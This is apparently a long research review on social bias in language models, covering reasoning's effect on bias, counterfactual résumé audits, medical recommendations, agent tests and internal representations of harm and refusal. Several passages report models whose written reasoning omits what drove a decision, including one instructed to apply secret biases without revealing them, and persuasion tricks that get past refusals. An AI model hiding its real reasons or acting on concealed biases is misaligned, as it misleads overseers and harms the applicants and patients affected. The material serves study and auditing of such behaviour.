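Many current chatbots write out their reasoning before they reply. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones gave the word association task to four families of models, with and without reasoning. They used 15 of the stereotypes on which the earlier models had shown consistent bias, and tested each 50 times.

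| Model | Bias without reasoning | Bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without), o3 (with) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The Claude result is the most informative because it compares a single model, Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning turned on and off, whereas the two OpenAI models differ in more than reasoning. Turning reasoning on cut Claude's bias by more than two thirds with no further training. Post-training therefore had not removed the associations, but it had given the model some way to override them, which it used mainly when it reasoned first.

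Reasoning made no significant difference to Gemini or Llama. Llama has no reasoning setting, so the researchers told it to think step by step instead, which may be a weaker treatment. Gemini has one, so its result needs another explanation, perhaps a difference in how Google trained it.

The effect also depended on the stereotype. Across all the models, it was largest for the link between race and guilt, followed by the link between gender and careers. It was close to zero for skin tone and body weight, where the labels are words like "dark" and "thin" that often describe things other than people. This fits the idea that a model's restraint depends on detecting that the subject is a social group.

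Apsel and Jones then tested words that are neutral in themselves but usually appear near positive or negative words, such as "restore" and "cause". Reasoning didn't weaken these associations in any of the models. Reasoning seems to make some models apply what they have learned about prejudice, rather than rely less on word associations in general. A reasoning model could also recognise the word list as a well-known bias test and answer accordingly, in which case the low bias score might not carry over to real work. Reading the model's reasoning may not settle this, because it can leave out what influenced the answer.

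A safety instruction in the prompt can have a similar effect. In *ImplicitBBQ*, adding one reduced bias by 59 per cent on average when the prompt only implied a person's group. The reduction ranged from 38 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B to 90 per cent for Qwen3-32B.

### How to tell removal from suppression

If post-training had removed a stereotype, the part of the model that produces it should have changed. Yahia and colleagues checked this in small versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. They again measured each model's preference for stereotyped sentences, then added random noise to the word for the group, which weakened the preference. Next they restored the model's original activity at a single point in the network and calculated how much of the preference came back:

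share recovered = (restored − noisy) / (original − noisy)

With invented numbers, if the preference is 0.10 at first, 0.02 with the noise and 0.08 after the repair, the share recovered is 0.75.

They then repaired each post-trained model with activity from its base model, and each base model with activity from its post-trained version. The borrowed activity worked about as well as the model's own. Post-training changed the strength of the preferences only modestly. Bias about professions, for instance, rose by 14 per cent in OLMo 2 and fell by 9 per cent in Llama 3.2. In these models, post-training clearly left the stereotypes in place. But the models had under two billion parameters, and they were reading plain sentences. Post-training should have the most effect when a model is replying to a user.

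Refusals are a more visible sign of suppression. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked seven recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to fill a blank with a social group. The models refused 13.6 per cent of the prompts that linked a race with something bad, but only 3.4 per cent of those that linked one with something good. When they answered, they almost always chose the stereotype. Some of those answers may be accurate reports of people's prejudice rather than signs of the models' own, since a typical prompt asked who "was considered pure and sacred".

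Some of the paper's results don't fit its broader claim that models resist stereotypes on obvious tests and reproduce them on subtle ones. GPT-5.4 mini refused 23 per cent of the openly discriminatory decisions but chose the stereotype in every one it answered. On the subtler task of completing sentences, it chose the stereotype only 57 per cent of the time.

Behaviour alone rarely shows why a model gets a particular score on a bias test. A low score can mean that the bias is gone or that the model still has it but doesn't express it, while a high score can mean that the model didn't detect race or that it did and still gave a biased answer. Researchers can distinguish these explanations if they have versions of the model from before and after safety training and can alter its internal activity.

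| Test on the post-trained model | If training removed the bias | If training suppresses it | If the model overlooks race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it new indirect tasks | Little bias | Bias wherever the suppression doesn't reach | Bias mainly where the racial cue is ambiguous |
| Weaken the features behind refusals and caution | Still little bias | Bias returns, even where race is obvious | Little change on the ambiguous tasks |
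| Strengthen its representation of race | Little change | Little change, if the representation was already strong | Bias falls |

The last test needs a control in which researchers strengthen an unrelated concept by the same amount, because any large disturbance might disrupt a model's usual behaviour. The tasks should use names or descriptions of people, not colour words. The same model can also give different results for different biases. For example, it might have lost an insult altogether, suppress a stereotype about crime, and fail to detect race in a word puzzle.

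The dialect bias seems more likely to come from the lack of dialect examples in feedback data, which Hofmann and colleagues pointed out, than from a model's failure to recognize African American English. If that failure alone explained the bias, naming the dialect should have reduced it, but in side-by-side comparisons by Kondapally and colleagues, naming the dialect more often made the bias worse.

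## Whether bias in language carries over into decisions

A chatbot that writes "black" next to "grenade" in a word puzzle hasn't yet treated anyone badly, but people suffer when a model rejects their job application or advises a doctor to skip a scan. Stereotyped language doesn't always carry over into such decisions. In several hiring tests, recent models have favoured the groups that the stereotypes disparage.

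### One résumé, two names

Most of these tests use counterfactual pairs, which are two inputs that differ only in a group marker. To test whether a model screens Black and white applicants alike, a tester can put the name Emily Walsh on one copy of a résumé and Lakisha Washington on another. The job posting, instructions and model settings stay the same. The tester submits each copy in a separate conversation, so that nothing in the input reveals the comparison, and asks for a yes-or-no decision on an interview.

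A single pair proves little, because a model that is nearly undecided may change its answer after any small change in the text. The tester therefore repeats the comparison with many résumés and names, and calculates

gap = 100 × (b − c) / N

Here N is the number of pairs, b is the number in which only the white-named copy is accepted, and c is the number in which only the Black-named copy is accepted. Subtracting one group's acceptance rate from the other's gives the same figure.

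Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model screens 100,000 applications, half from islanders and half from equally qualified mainlanders. It selects 26 per cent of the islanders and 30 per cent of the mainlanders for interviews. That gives the islanders 13,000 interviews and the mainlanders 15,000, so a gap of four percentage points means 2,000 fewer interviews for the islanders.

The number of people affected can be much larger than the gap in interview rates suggests. If 50,000 islanders apply, and their names turn a yes into a no in 12 per cent of cases and a no into a yes in 8 per cent, the gap is four points, but 6,000 of them lose an interview because of their names and 4,000 gain one.

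American regulators often treat a ratio below four fifths between the two rates as a warning sign. The islanders' ratio is 26/30, or 0.87, which is above that threshold. Rates of 6 and 10 per cent are also four points apart, but their ratio is 0.6, which is below it.

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentFairBench* that a name can suggest social class as well as race, so a gap between names isn't necessarily a response to race alone.

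### Hiring

Economists developed this method to test human employers. In one American experiment with about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large companies, employers called back applicants with distinctively white names 1.6 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models a similar test, with 24,024 pairs for each model. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. Most of the newer models also favoured women. The evidence for a change between generations is limited because it includes only one older model.

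The prompts in that test gave little more than a job title, a company, a location and a short profile. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) put different names on real résumés from people in information technology, and always told the models not to discriminate. The models treated the groups almost equally when the prompts were plain, but the gaps were much larger when the prompts were more like an employer's.

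The researchers then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. When the researchers asked the commercial models to reason briefly before answering, the gap disappeared, but it returned when they also told the models to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. The models' reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

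The gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. They stayed about the same size after the researchers deleted all the phrases on Meta's page that might have encouraged this, such as "people from all backgrounds". A description of the defence contractor Palantir, for a job in Texas, had a similar effect.

Removing names from résumés doesn't eliminate the bias either. Karvonen and Marks took anonymous résumés and added membership in an alumni group for either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The models favoured the candidates from the historically Black colleges.

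### Editing the representation of race

Since instructions weren't reliable, Karvonen and Marks changed the models' internal activity:

1. They found a direction u that stands for race, much as other researchers had found persona vectors, from the scaled difference between a model's average activity on texts about Black people and on texts about white people.
2. They found the midpoint b between the two groups along that direction.
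3. While the model read a résumé, they moved its activity v to the midpoint:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

If the activity along u averages 3 for one group and 1 for the other, the midpoint is 2, and résumés that would have produced 2.6 or 1.2 now both produce 2. The researchers did the same for gender, at every layer of the network.

The edit cut the gaps in four open models to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually to below 1. It also reduced the gap between colleges, even though the directions came from a separate set of invented scenarios. This is good evidence that the models' representations of race and gender help cause the biased decisions, which a comparison of names alone can't show.

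The edit had side effects in some models. Gemma 3 12B lost 3.7 points on a test of general knowledge, and its acceptance rate in the realistic setting rose from 53.5 to 67 per cent. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. But even if a model closed a 12-point gap entirely by accepting more candidates from the disadvantaged group, its average rate would rise by only 6 points, so the edit probably made this model more lenient overall. An employer that rents a commercial chatbot usually can't make this edit because it has no access to the model's internal activity.

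### What a reversed gap means for the corpus view

GPT-3.5 favours white names, as human employers do, but most of the newer models don't. If models simply reproduced the patterns in their pretraining text, one would expect the newer models to favour white names too.

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first pushed models past neutrality and that later methods brought them back towards it. This is plausible, but they didn't test any base models. Model size or design could also matter, since the small Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names and the larger Llama 3.3 70B had no clear gap.

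A defender of the corpus view could reply that a lot of recent writing about recruitment at large companies concerns diversity. A model playing a recruiter at Meta might then favour Black candidates because recruiters in such texts say they want to hire more of them. Deleting the diversity phrases from the prompt doesn't rule this out, because the prompt still named the company. Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by giving the same résumés to a base model and its post-trained version.

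The reversed gap is also hard to reconcile with the view that models have a general prejudice against Black people. In Törnberg's tests, models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable but marked down African American English. An applicant called Lakisha could therefore gain from her name but lose from the way she writes. A gap in her favour is still unfair to a rejected candidate with the same résumé.

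Other audits have had different results. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found little or no name-based bias in four models that assessed 210 résumés for 14 kinds of job. An earlier audit by Lippens found that GPT-4 disadvantaged African American and Moroccan applicants. An employer can't safely infer from one published audit whether its own system is biased, or in which direction.

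### Decisions compared with summaries

A model can make biased decisions about people without describing them in a biased way. *Discrimination by LLMs* (Huijzer and Chen, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on 70 short requests in English and Dutch, such as applications for a mortgage, a visa or parole. It varied the applicant's age, gender and background, and measured the probability that each model would answer yes.

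Both models tended to favour African Americans, women and younger people, especially when the prompt stated these traits instead of implying them with a name. For GPT-4o's answers to the English requests, stating that the applicant was African American rather than European American raised the odds of a yes by about 39 per cent. On the 18 requests without a near-certain answer, it raised the probability of a yes by 7.6 percentage points. The largest difference in the study, 19 percentage points in Dutch, is less reliable because it comes from only ten requests.

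The models didn't favour every minority. GPT-3.5 was less likely to answer yes for Turkish applicants than for European Americans. This might be because post-training concentrated on the groups that American companies worry about most, though the experiment doesn't test this.

Huijzer and Chen then had the models summarise the same requests. They removed words that revealed the applicant's group and asked for a yes or no based on the summary alone. If a model's summaries had emphasised the weaknesses of one group's applications, they should have led to fewer approvals for that group. Only one of 64 comparisons showed a significant difference, fewer than the three or so expected by chance. The summaries also barely differed in length or tone between groups.

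In this experiment, the bias arose when the model made decisions, so an auditor who read only its summaries would have missed it. The best of several instructions to be fair reduced the gaps between groups by about 27 per cent on average, leaving most of the gaps in place.

### Medicine

In medicine, unlike in hiring, a person's group can sometimes be relevant to the decision, so an unequal recommendation isn't always biased. Omar and colleagues tested nine models for a study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, they gave each of 1,000 emergency cases 32 different patient backgrounds while keeping the clinical details the same, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations.

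The models recommended advanced scans, such as CT or MRI, more often for patients with high incomes, and were more likely to recommend no further tests for those with low incomes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that the models more often directed patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments. They recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as for other patients. Clinical reasoning and guidelines did not support these differences.

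A patient's label could justify different care if it changes how likely an illness is or which treatment would work. A doctor might reasonably keep a homeless patient with pneumonia in hospital for longer, because the patient has nowhere warm to recover. Homelessness is a much weaker reason for an invasive procedure. A higher rate of depression in a group might justify an extra question about mood, but it could hardly justify six times as many assessments for patients with identical symptoms.

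The difference by income is the hardest to defend, because poverty does not make a head injury less likely to need a scan. A doctor might discuss the cost with a patient who has to pay, but that is different from recommending less care without mentioning cost.

Extra care can do harm, since invasive procedures carry risks and an unnecessary psychiatric referral can be humiliating. The models may therefore have harmed the groups they sent for extra treatment as well as those they sent home.

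*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, found that bias varied with the model and the task. One model, Qwen, suggested more transfers for patients without insurance and estimated that women needed less pain medication. The transfers might reflect what hospitals do with patients who can't pay, in which case the model was copying an existing injustice. Giving women less pain relief for the same condition seems hard to justify.

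These results fit the corpus view better than the hiring results do, because the differences by income and insurance resemble familiar inequalities in health care. Developers may also have worked harder to correct bias by race and gender than by income.

### When the model plays the person

Researchers can also have a model make decisions as a member of a group. Li, Shirado and Das (2025) did this in *Actions Speak Louder Than Words* to look for biases that models reject when asked about them directly. Each model wrote 100 short biographies for every identity, such as "female" or "very conservative", and then acted as each character in one of four situations. The characters had to decide whether to flee a possible flood, join a protest against official advice, share a negative article about a political opponent, or train as an astronaut rather than a plumber.

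The researchers measured the differences with the demographic parity difference:

DPD = highest group's rate of making a choice − lowest group's rate

The demographic parity difference (DPD) is 0 if all groups make a choice at the same rate and 1 if one group always makes it and another never does. In GPT-4o's version of the protest, 1 of 100 Asian characters joined and all 100 Black characters did, so the DPD for race was 0.99.

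Li and colleagues studied race, gender and political ideology in each situation, 12 combinations in all. GPT-4o's characters differed significantly in 11 of them. When the researchers instead described a choice and asked GPT-4o which group the person probably belonged to, it showed significant bias in only one combination.

The contrast comes partly from the study's design. GPT-4o could answer "unknown" to the direct question, but the characters had to choose. When requesting each biography, the researchers also asked how the person would be likely to behave in that situation, so the stereotype could enter the biography before the character made any decision. When they left that question out, GPT-4o's racial and gender differences in the flood scenario disappeared.

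Li and colleagues' experiment measures how GPT-4o portrays groups, not how it treats them. The model wasn't deciding whether to hire an Asian applicant or arrest a Black protester. Some of its portrayals also exaggerated real differences. Li and colleagues found six predictions in research on human behaviour that they could compare with their results, such as that women are more likely than men to evacuate. The results matched all six in direction, but the simulated differences were often extreme.

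Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, used the same method on GPT-5.4 and collected 506 everyday situations in which characters from different groups made significantly different choices. In one, only a quarter of the very conservative characters filled in the census online, while all the others did. In nearly half of the situations, all 20 characters in at least one group made the same choice. The researchers searched for differences and rewrote scenarios that showed none, so the total doesn't indicate how common the problem is.

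In more than 90 per cent of the 306 situations repeated on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, the groups' choices followed a similar order. But these models played the same characters as GPT-5.4, so stereotypes already in the biographies may explain part of the agreement.

Biased portrayals can still lead to worse treatment. If a city used such a simulation for planning, it might cut online services for conservative areas because the simulated residents there all preferred paper. A personal assistant might phone a clinic for a Native American user instead of booking online, leaving the user without a written record. Alexander and colleagues raise both possibilities but didn't test any working assistant.

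### Agents that act

An agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, often with tools such as a browser or a database. Small biases could build up over many steps, so agents might discriminate more than chatbots that answer once. Morla and colleagues tested for this in hiring, lending and medical triage, using three Claude models and Llama 3.1 8B. Each case had six versions, with names that suggested a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. The models decided at once, after reasoning, after imagining a debate between two reviewers, or with the option to request more information.

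They first had to correct a mistake of their own. A gap between groups means little unless it is larger than the random variation in a model's scores. In an early draft, they compared the spread between the highest and lowest of six groups with the difference between two repeated runs. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they took for substantial bias. But the highest and lowest of six random scores usually lie further apart than two random scores do. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected ratio is

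2.534σ / 1.128σ ≈ 2.25

Nearly all of the apparent bias was therefore an error of comparison.

After the correction, 4 of 34 combinations of model, task and procedure showed a significant difference between groups. All four were in hiring, and each time applicants with white men's names scored lowest, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. The differences did not grow steadily as the procedure became more elaborate. These results are only weak evidence about agents, because each decision took a single call to the model and no tools ran. A model could ask for more information but never received any.

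*AgentFairBench* therefore doesn't show what happens when an agent really acts. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) comes closer to testing this, with tasks that include commerce and database management. Giving an agent an irrelevant demographic identity or profession reduced its performance by up to 26.2 per cent. But this measures how well an agent works with an assigned identity, not how it treats users. Users would be treated unequally if a company matched each agent's identity to its user's, because some would get a less capable assistant.

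### From a test to a lost job

Counterfactual pairs show that a name or a label can change a model's decision, but not that stereotyped language causes biased decisions or even reliably predicts them. In tests by Bai and colleagues, GPT-4's word associations predicted its choices. But in tests by Jung and colleagues, lower racism scores went with more biased housing advice, and in the Hofmann experiments, stronger stereotypes didn't consistently go with more death sentences.

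Researchers could test for a causal link by weakening one stereotype inside a model, such as the belief that a group is lazy, and checking whether the model's hiring decisions change. Karvonen and Marks's edit neutralises race as a whole, so it doesn't isolate the effect of one stereotype. A model might favour or reject a group for reasons unrelated to any particular stereotype.

A biased recommendation also won't necessarily change what happens to a person, since a recruiter or doctor may overrule it. Roy and colleagues cite a résumé-screening experiment in which a model's biased recommendations did influence the people reviewing them. Human reviewers may also fail to recognise a stereotype they share. Some of the people who assessed GPT-5.4's characters for Alexander and colleagues dismissed differences between groups as realistic.

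Evidence from real workplaces is much more limited. In the best-known American case, *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants allege that Workday's screening software discriminated by race, sex, age and disability. Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that a federal judge refused to dismiss the discrimination claims. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), more than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and in November 2026 Workday asked the court to stop applicants from suing as a group. Workday says it made none of the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined.

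These are allegations and a company's defence, not findings of discrimination. The disputed features compare résumés with job postings, rate how well applications fit, and find past applicants for recruiters. Software can do all this without a chatbot, so even a verdict against Workday might provide little evidence about language models. An employer could provide better evidence by running counterfactual pairs through its own screening system and recording how often its recruiters followed any biased recommendations.

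## Whether the model represents a biased action as harmful

An employer who runs counterfactual pairs through a screening system can learn that it marks some applicants down, but not whether the model represented this as wrong. People who call a chatbot racist often assume that it knew what it was doing. Testing that assumption first requires deciding what would count as a model knowing that its action is harmful.

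### Four meanings and one rejected applicant

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) reports that, across 29 models, hiring decisions tended to favour women and Black candidates but penalise disabled ones. Suppose a model that is biased against disabled candidates screens two copies of a bookkeeper's résumé, one listing the applicant as treasurer of a chess club and the other as treasurer of a club for deaf people. The model offers the chess club treasurer an interview and rejects the other applicant, citing a lack of experience with large accounts.

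"The model represents this rejection as harmful" could mean at least four things.

| Meaning | What it would look like here | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model says so when asked | It agrees that rejecting someone for being deaf is wrong | Ask it |
| It mentions the harm while deciding | Its reasoning notes that the rejection may be discriminatory | Read the reasoning |
| It has an internal representation of the harm at that moment | A pattern of activity that stands for harm or unfairness is present as it decides | Measure the activity |
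| That representation affects the decision | Strengthening or weakening the pattern changes who gets the interview | Alter the activity and repeat the decision |

Nearly any current chatbot would meet the first condition, because it can explain why employers shouldn't discriminate against deaf people. But it may not connect that general knowledge with this rejection. If the employer asks whether the club affected the decision, the model will probably say no, and that answer may have little to do with how it made the decision. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that models' apparent introspection is often an illusion, because they may make up claims about their mental states.

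Models can sometimes report their own tendencies. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose things such as condos and refrigerators for 100 invented people, using a randomly assigned weight for each product feature. The models were then asked in a separate conversation how heavily they weighted each feature, and their answers correlated with the true weights at 0.54 and 0.50. Models without the training could not guess the weights. But the training might have taught the two models facts about their preferences, in which case they were recalling those facts rather than observing how they decided. Even a correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70 per cent of the variation in the weights unexplained, so an employer couldn't rely on such a report to rule out discrimination.

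A model could also represent the harm without this changing its decision, much as a driver can see a speed limit and ignore it. If the representation made the model less likely to reject the applicant, the model would have something like a working conscience, whereas becoming more likely to reject the applicant because doing so was harmful would be much closer to malice.

### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

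The most systematic study of what models leave out of their reasoning comes from Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They looked for unverbalised biases, meaning influences on a decision that the model's written reasoning doesn't cite. Earlier audits mostly tested traits that the researchers had chosen, such as race. This method also automates the choice of what to test:

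1. A program sorts the applications into 10 groups of similar ones and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30 and proposes attributes that might influence a decision. It doesn't see the tested model's decisions.
2. For each attribute, a language model writes two versions of many applications, one that adds or strengthens the attribute and one that removes or weakens it.
3. The tested model reasons about each version and then accepts or rejects it.
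4. The researchers count the pairs in which the decision changed. If b pairs changed in one direction and c in the other, a standard test called McNemar's computes

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

5. Another model reads the reasoning in those pairs. If more than 30 per cent of them cite the attribute as a reason, the researchers drop it from the list of unverbalised biases.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that adding an attribute to 2,500 applications turns 220 rejections into acceptances and 130 acceptances into rejections. The acceptance rate rises by 3.6 percentage points, and χ² is 90²/350, or about 23. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time. Arcuschin and colleagues use a much stricter threshold than this, because testing dozens of attributes will produce a few apparent effects by luck.

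They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, on three kinds of decision.

| Decision | Gender | Race or ethnicity | Other unverbalised biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job interview | Five models favoured women | Five favoured Black-sounding names | One favoured Spanish speakers |
| Loan | Five favoured women | Two favoured minorities | Three favoured fluent English, two a formal tone, one minority religions |
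| University admission | Three favoured women | Four favoured minorities | None |

Claude Sonnet 4 showed the religious bias, approving applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. One pair of applications had the same finances and differed only in a sentence about religion. The model treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. Neither explanation mentioned religion. Among the responses in which the decision changed, only 12.4 per cent cited it.

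Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic influence and let the user decide whether an influence is unfair. For example, a formal tone seems a poor predictor of loan repayment, but fluent English might matter in some jobs.

About a third of the detected biases had 95 per cent confidence intervals that included zero, which is odd for effects that passed such a strict test. The intervals may have been calculated without accounting for the pairing of the applications, which would make the intervals too wide. The consistency of the results is more reassuring, since every gender effect favoured women and every race effect favoured minorities.

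Grok's responses show why a model's mention of race is hard to interpret. On one attribute related to race, Grok discussed the applicant's race in 67.5 per cent of its ordinary responses, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions it called such details irrelevant, but in admissions it sometimes counted them in the applicant's favour. A model that calls race irrelevant has noticed it, but may still have been influenced by it and may not have considered whether that influence would be unfair. *Biases in the Blind Spot* checked whether models cited the attribute, which is a much lower standard than recognising a harm.

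### Biased answers and biased reasoning

In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) asked whether biased answers come with biased reasoning. They gave five small open models questions about social groups, such as which of two people committed a crime, with "not enough information" as one option. Another model, Llama 3 70B, judged whether each piece of written reasoning was biased. Bias in the answers usually rose with bias in the reasoning, but the correlation was below 0.6 for every model and kind of bias. The researchers conclude that, unlike people, models that make biased decisions don't always have biased thoughts.

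The correlations can't support much of that conclusion. The researchers counted every incorrect answer as biased, so a model that misread a question could give a "biased" answer without any biased reasoning. The highest possible correlation between two yes-or-no labels can also be low. Suppose 30 per cent of answers and 10 per cent of the reasoning are biased, and biased reasoning always leads to a biased answer. The correlation would still be only 0.51, because most of the biased answers would come without biased reasoning.

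The contrast with people is doubtful too. If Juliet, the philosophy professor in Schwitzgebel's example, wrote down her reasons for a biased grade, they might look fair.

Rajwal and colleagues have better evidence that written reasoning can affect an answer. Adding a model's own unbiased reasoning to the prompt made its answers fairer, while adding biased reasoning made them worse. The reasoning is therefore worth reading, but a model may still be biased even if its reasoning shows no bias.

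### Why silence isn't absence

A model's written reasoning need not include every influence on its decision. Arcuschin and colleagues showed this when they tested their method, which detects biases by comparing decisions. They used the system prompt to give 40 secret biases to Gemma 3 27B, which it was to apply without revealing them in its reasoning. The method caught 34 of the 40 and got the direction right every time. In those 34 cases, the model must have carried some information about the bias, because it was following an instruction about it, yet its reasoning revealed too little for the bias to count as verbalised.

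Information can also influence a model's reasoning in ways that someone searching the text for suspicious words could easily miss. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) traced how changes inside a model affected what it then wrote. Much of the influence passed through the model's activity at the words of the question and at filler words, rather than at the meaningful words of the response. This influence changed how the model framed its reasoning and sometimes changed its answer.

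Models can represent a judgment that they refuse to state. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) used linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a model's internal activity. The probes could use activity from innocuous prompts to predict some of the answers that models gave only when their refusals were bypassed, such as estimates of the average IQ of people in an occupation. The probes' estimates also correlated with the models' choices between two options. This doesn't prove that the hidden estimates caused the choices, but it makes a refusal weak evidence that a model represents no judgment.

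A model can also represent race internally when its decisions look fair. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications, identical except that one had a Black-sounding name and the other a white-sounding name. The model approved both groups equally often, but the average difference between its internal activity for the two groups grew from layer to layer until just before the end. Adding this difference to the model's activity in its middle layers could reverse nearly all of the decisions in some tests. In Gemma, pushing white-named applications towards the Black pattern had much more effect than the reverse, while Qwen2.5 showed the opposite asymmetry.

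These reversals don't show that the hidden difference affects ordinary decisions, because the smallest push that Tripathy and Buckmann used was five times the average natural difference and the largest was 40 times. The equal approval rates suggest that the difference had little net effect. The reversals do show that the model could be made to discriminate, which matters if someone tampers with it. The researchers also found a representation of the applicant's group, and a model can represent that someone is Black without representing any harm to them.

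### Separate directions for harm and refusal

Researchers have looked for internal representations of harm mostly by studying dangerous requests. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues showed that a model can comply with a request it represents as harmful and refuse one it represents as harmless.

Zhao and colleagues recorded each model's activity at two points, the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some formatting marks. At the end of the request, harmful requests produced similar activity whether or not the model went on to refuse them. By the end of the prompt, the activity instead grouped requests by whether the model would refuse. They calculated a harmfulness direction from the activity at the end of the request, using the same method as for a persona vector. They also found a separate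 direction for refusal.

Pushing a model along either direction made it refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show that the two directions meant different things. The researchers therefore asked after each harmless request whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". The model generally still answered "No" when pushed towards refusal, but switched to "Certainly" when pushed towards harmfulness. This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgment of harm and doesn't merely trigger words of refusal.

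Some tricks that get models to help with dangerous requests suppress the refusal signal but leave the harm signal largely in place, so the harm signal can help detect them. A detector based on the harm signal in Qwen2 caught 75 per cent of requests that used persuasion to get past the model's safeguards, while Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety model, caught 17.8 per cent.

A later study, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), supports the separation but finds differences between models. It repeated the harm question and found that pushing along the harm direction changed 33 per cent of a Qwen model's answers. An apparent effect in Llama 3.1 8B disappeared in a stricter test.

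Reblitz-Richardson also asked how much of a model's moral knowledge its refusals use. The study built a set of directions from moral stories, fables and ethical scenarios, then took 42 pairs of similar requests on which OLMo 3 7B made opposite moral judgments. Swapping the model's activity between the two requests in a pair changed both its moral judgment and its tendency to refuse. The next step was to swap only the activity along some of the moral directions and measure how much of the full effect remained:

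| Moral directions swapped | Share of the effect on moral judgment | Share of the effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

The model's moral judgments used more of this knowledge as the number of directions grew, but its refusals levelled off at about what a single harm direction could explain. With 42 pairs, the final gap between the two columns could be due to chance, though refusals levelled off in both runs that made up the sample. In contrast, Llama 3.1 8B's refusals drew on broad moral content about as much as its judgments did.

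If OLMo is typical, a model could condemn discrimination when asked about it and still have no safeguard that responds to it. A résumé contains no threats or instructions for making a bomb, so the part of the model that controls refusal would have little to detect.

### A probe for discriminatory decisions

No published study appears to have applied a harmfulness probe to biased decisions, though some come close. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained separate probes for 55 kinds of harmful content, including racial hate and employment scams. In an exploratory blog post, *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, Maruyama and Pace found a direction for prompts about discrimination that overlapped only partly with their direction for harm in general. Both projects studied content that is explicitly about something harmful, but a discriminatory rejection can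 be politely worded and mention only an ordinary topic such as bookkeeping.

Better equipment won't solve this problem, because the harm in a biased decision isn't evident from the model's input, whereas the harm in a request for help with a poison is. Rejecting an applicant who lists a deaf club is discriminatory because the model would have interviewed the same person without that entry, but the model receives only one of the two résumés. To represent its decision as discriminatory, it would need information about what influenced that decision, and the experiments on introspection give little reason to assume it has that information.

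The choice of probe also matters, because a probe for harm might miss much of what a model represents about unfairness. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trained probes for six moral themes, including harm and fairness, and found that their directions overlapped but were distinct, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.26. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) offers a more suitable starting point. It identifies sets of neurons tied to two principles of fairness: treating everyone alike, and recognising when a difference between groups matters. Altering these neurons had effects specific to each principle.

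An experiment on the rejected bookkeeper could go as follows:

1. Write pairs of scenarios about housing and schools that use nearly the same words, such as a landlord who rejects a deaf tenant for being deaf and one who rejects a deaf tenant for failing to pay rent.
2. Record the model's activity on both kinds of scenario and subtract the averages to get an unfairness direction v.
3. Test v on new wording, and on a model that has secret instructions to reject deaf applicants. If v can't detect deliberate discrimination, finding nothing in the real test would mean little.
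4. Collect résumés that mention the deaf club and that the model rejects. For each, check whether replacing the club with the chess club changes the decision.
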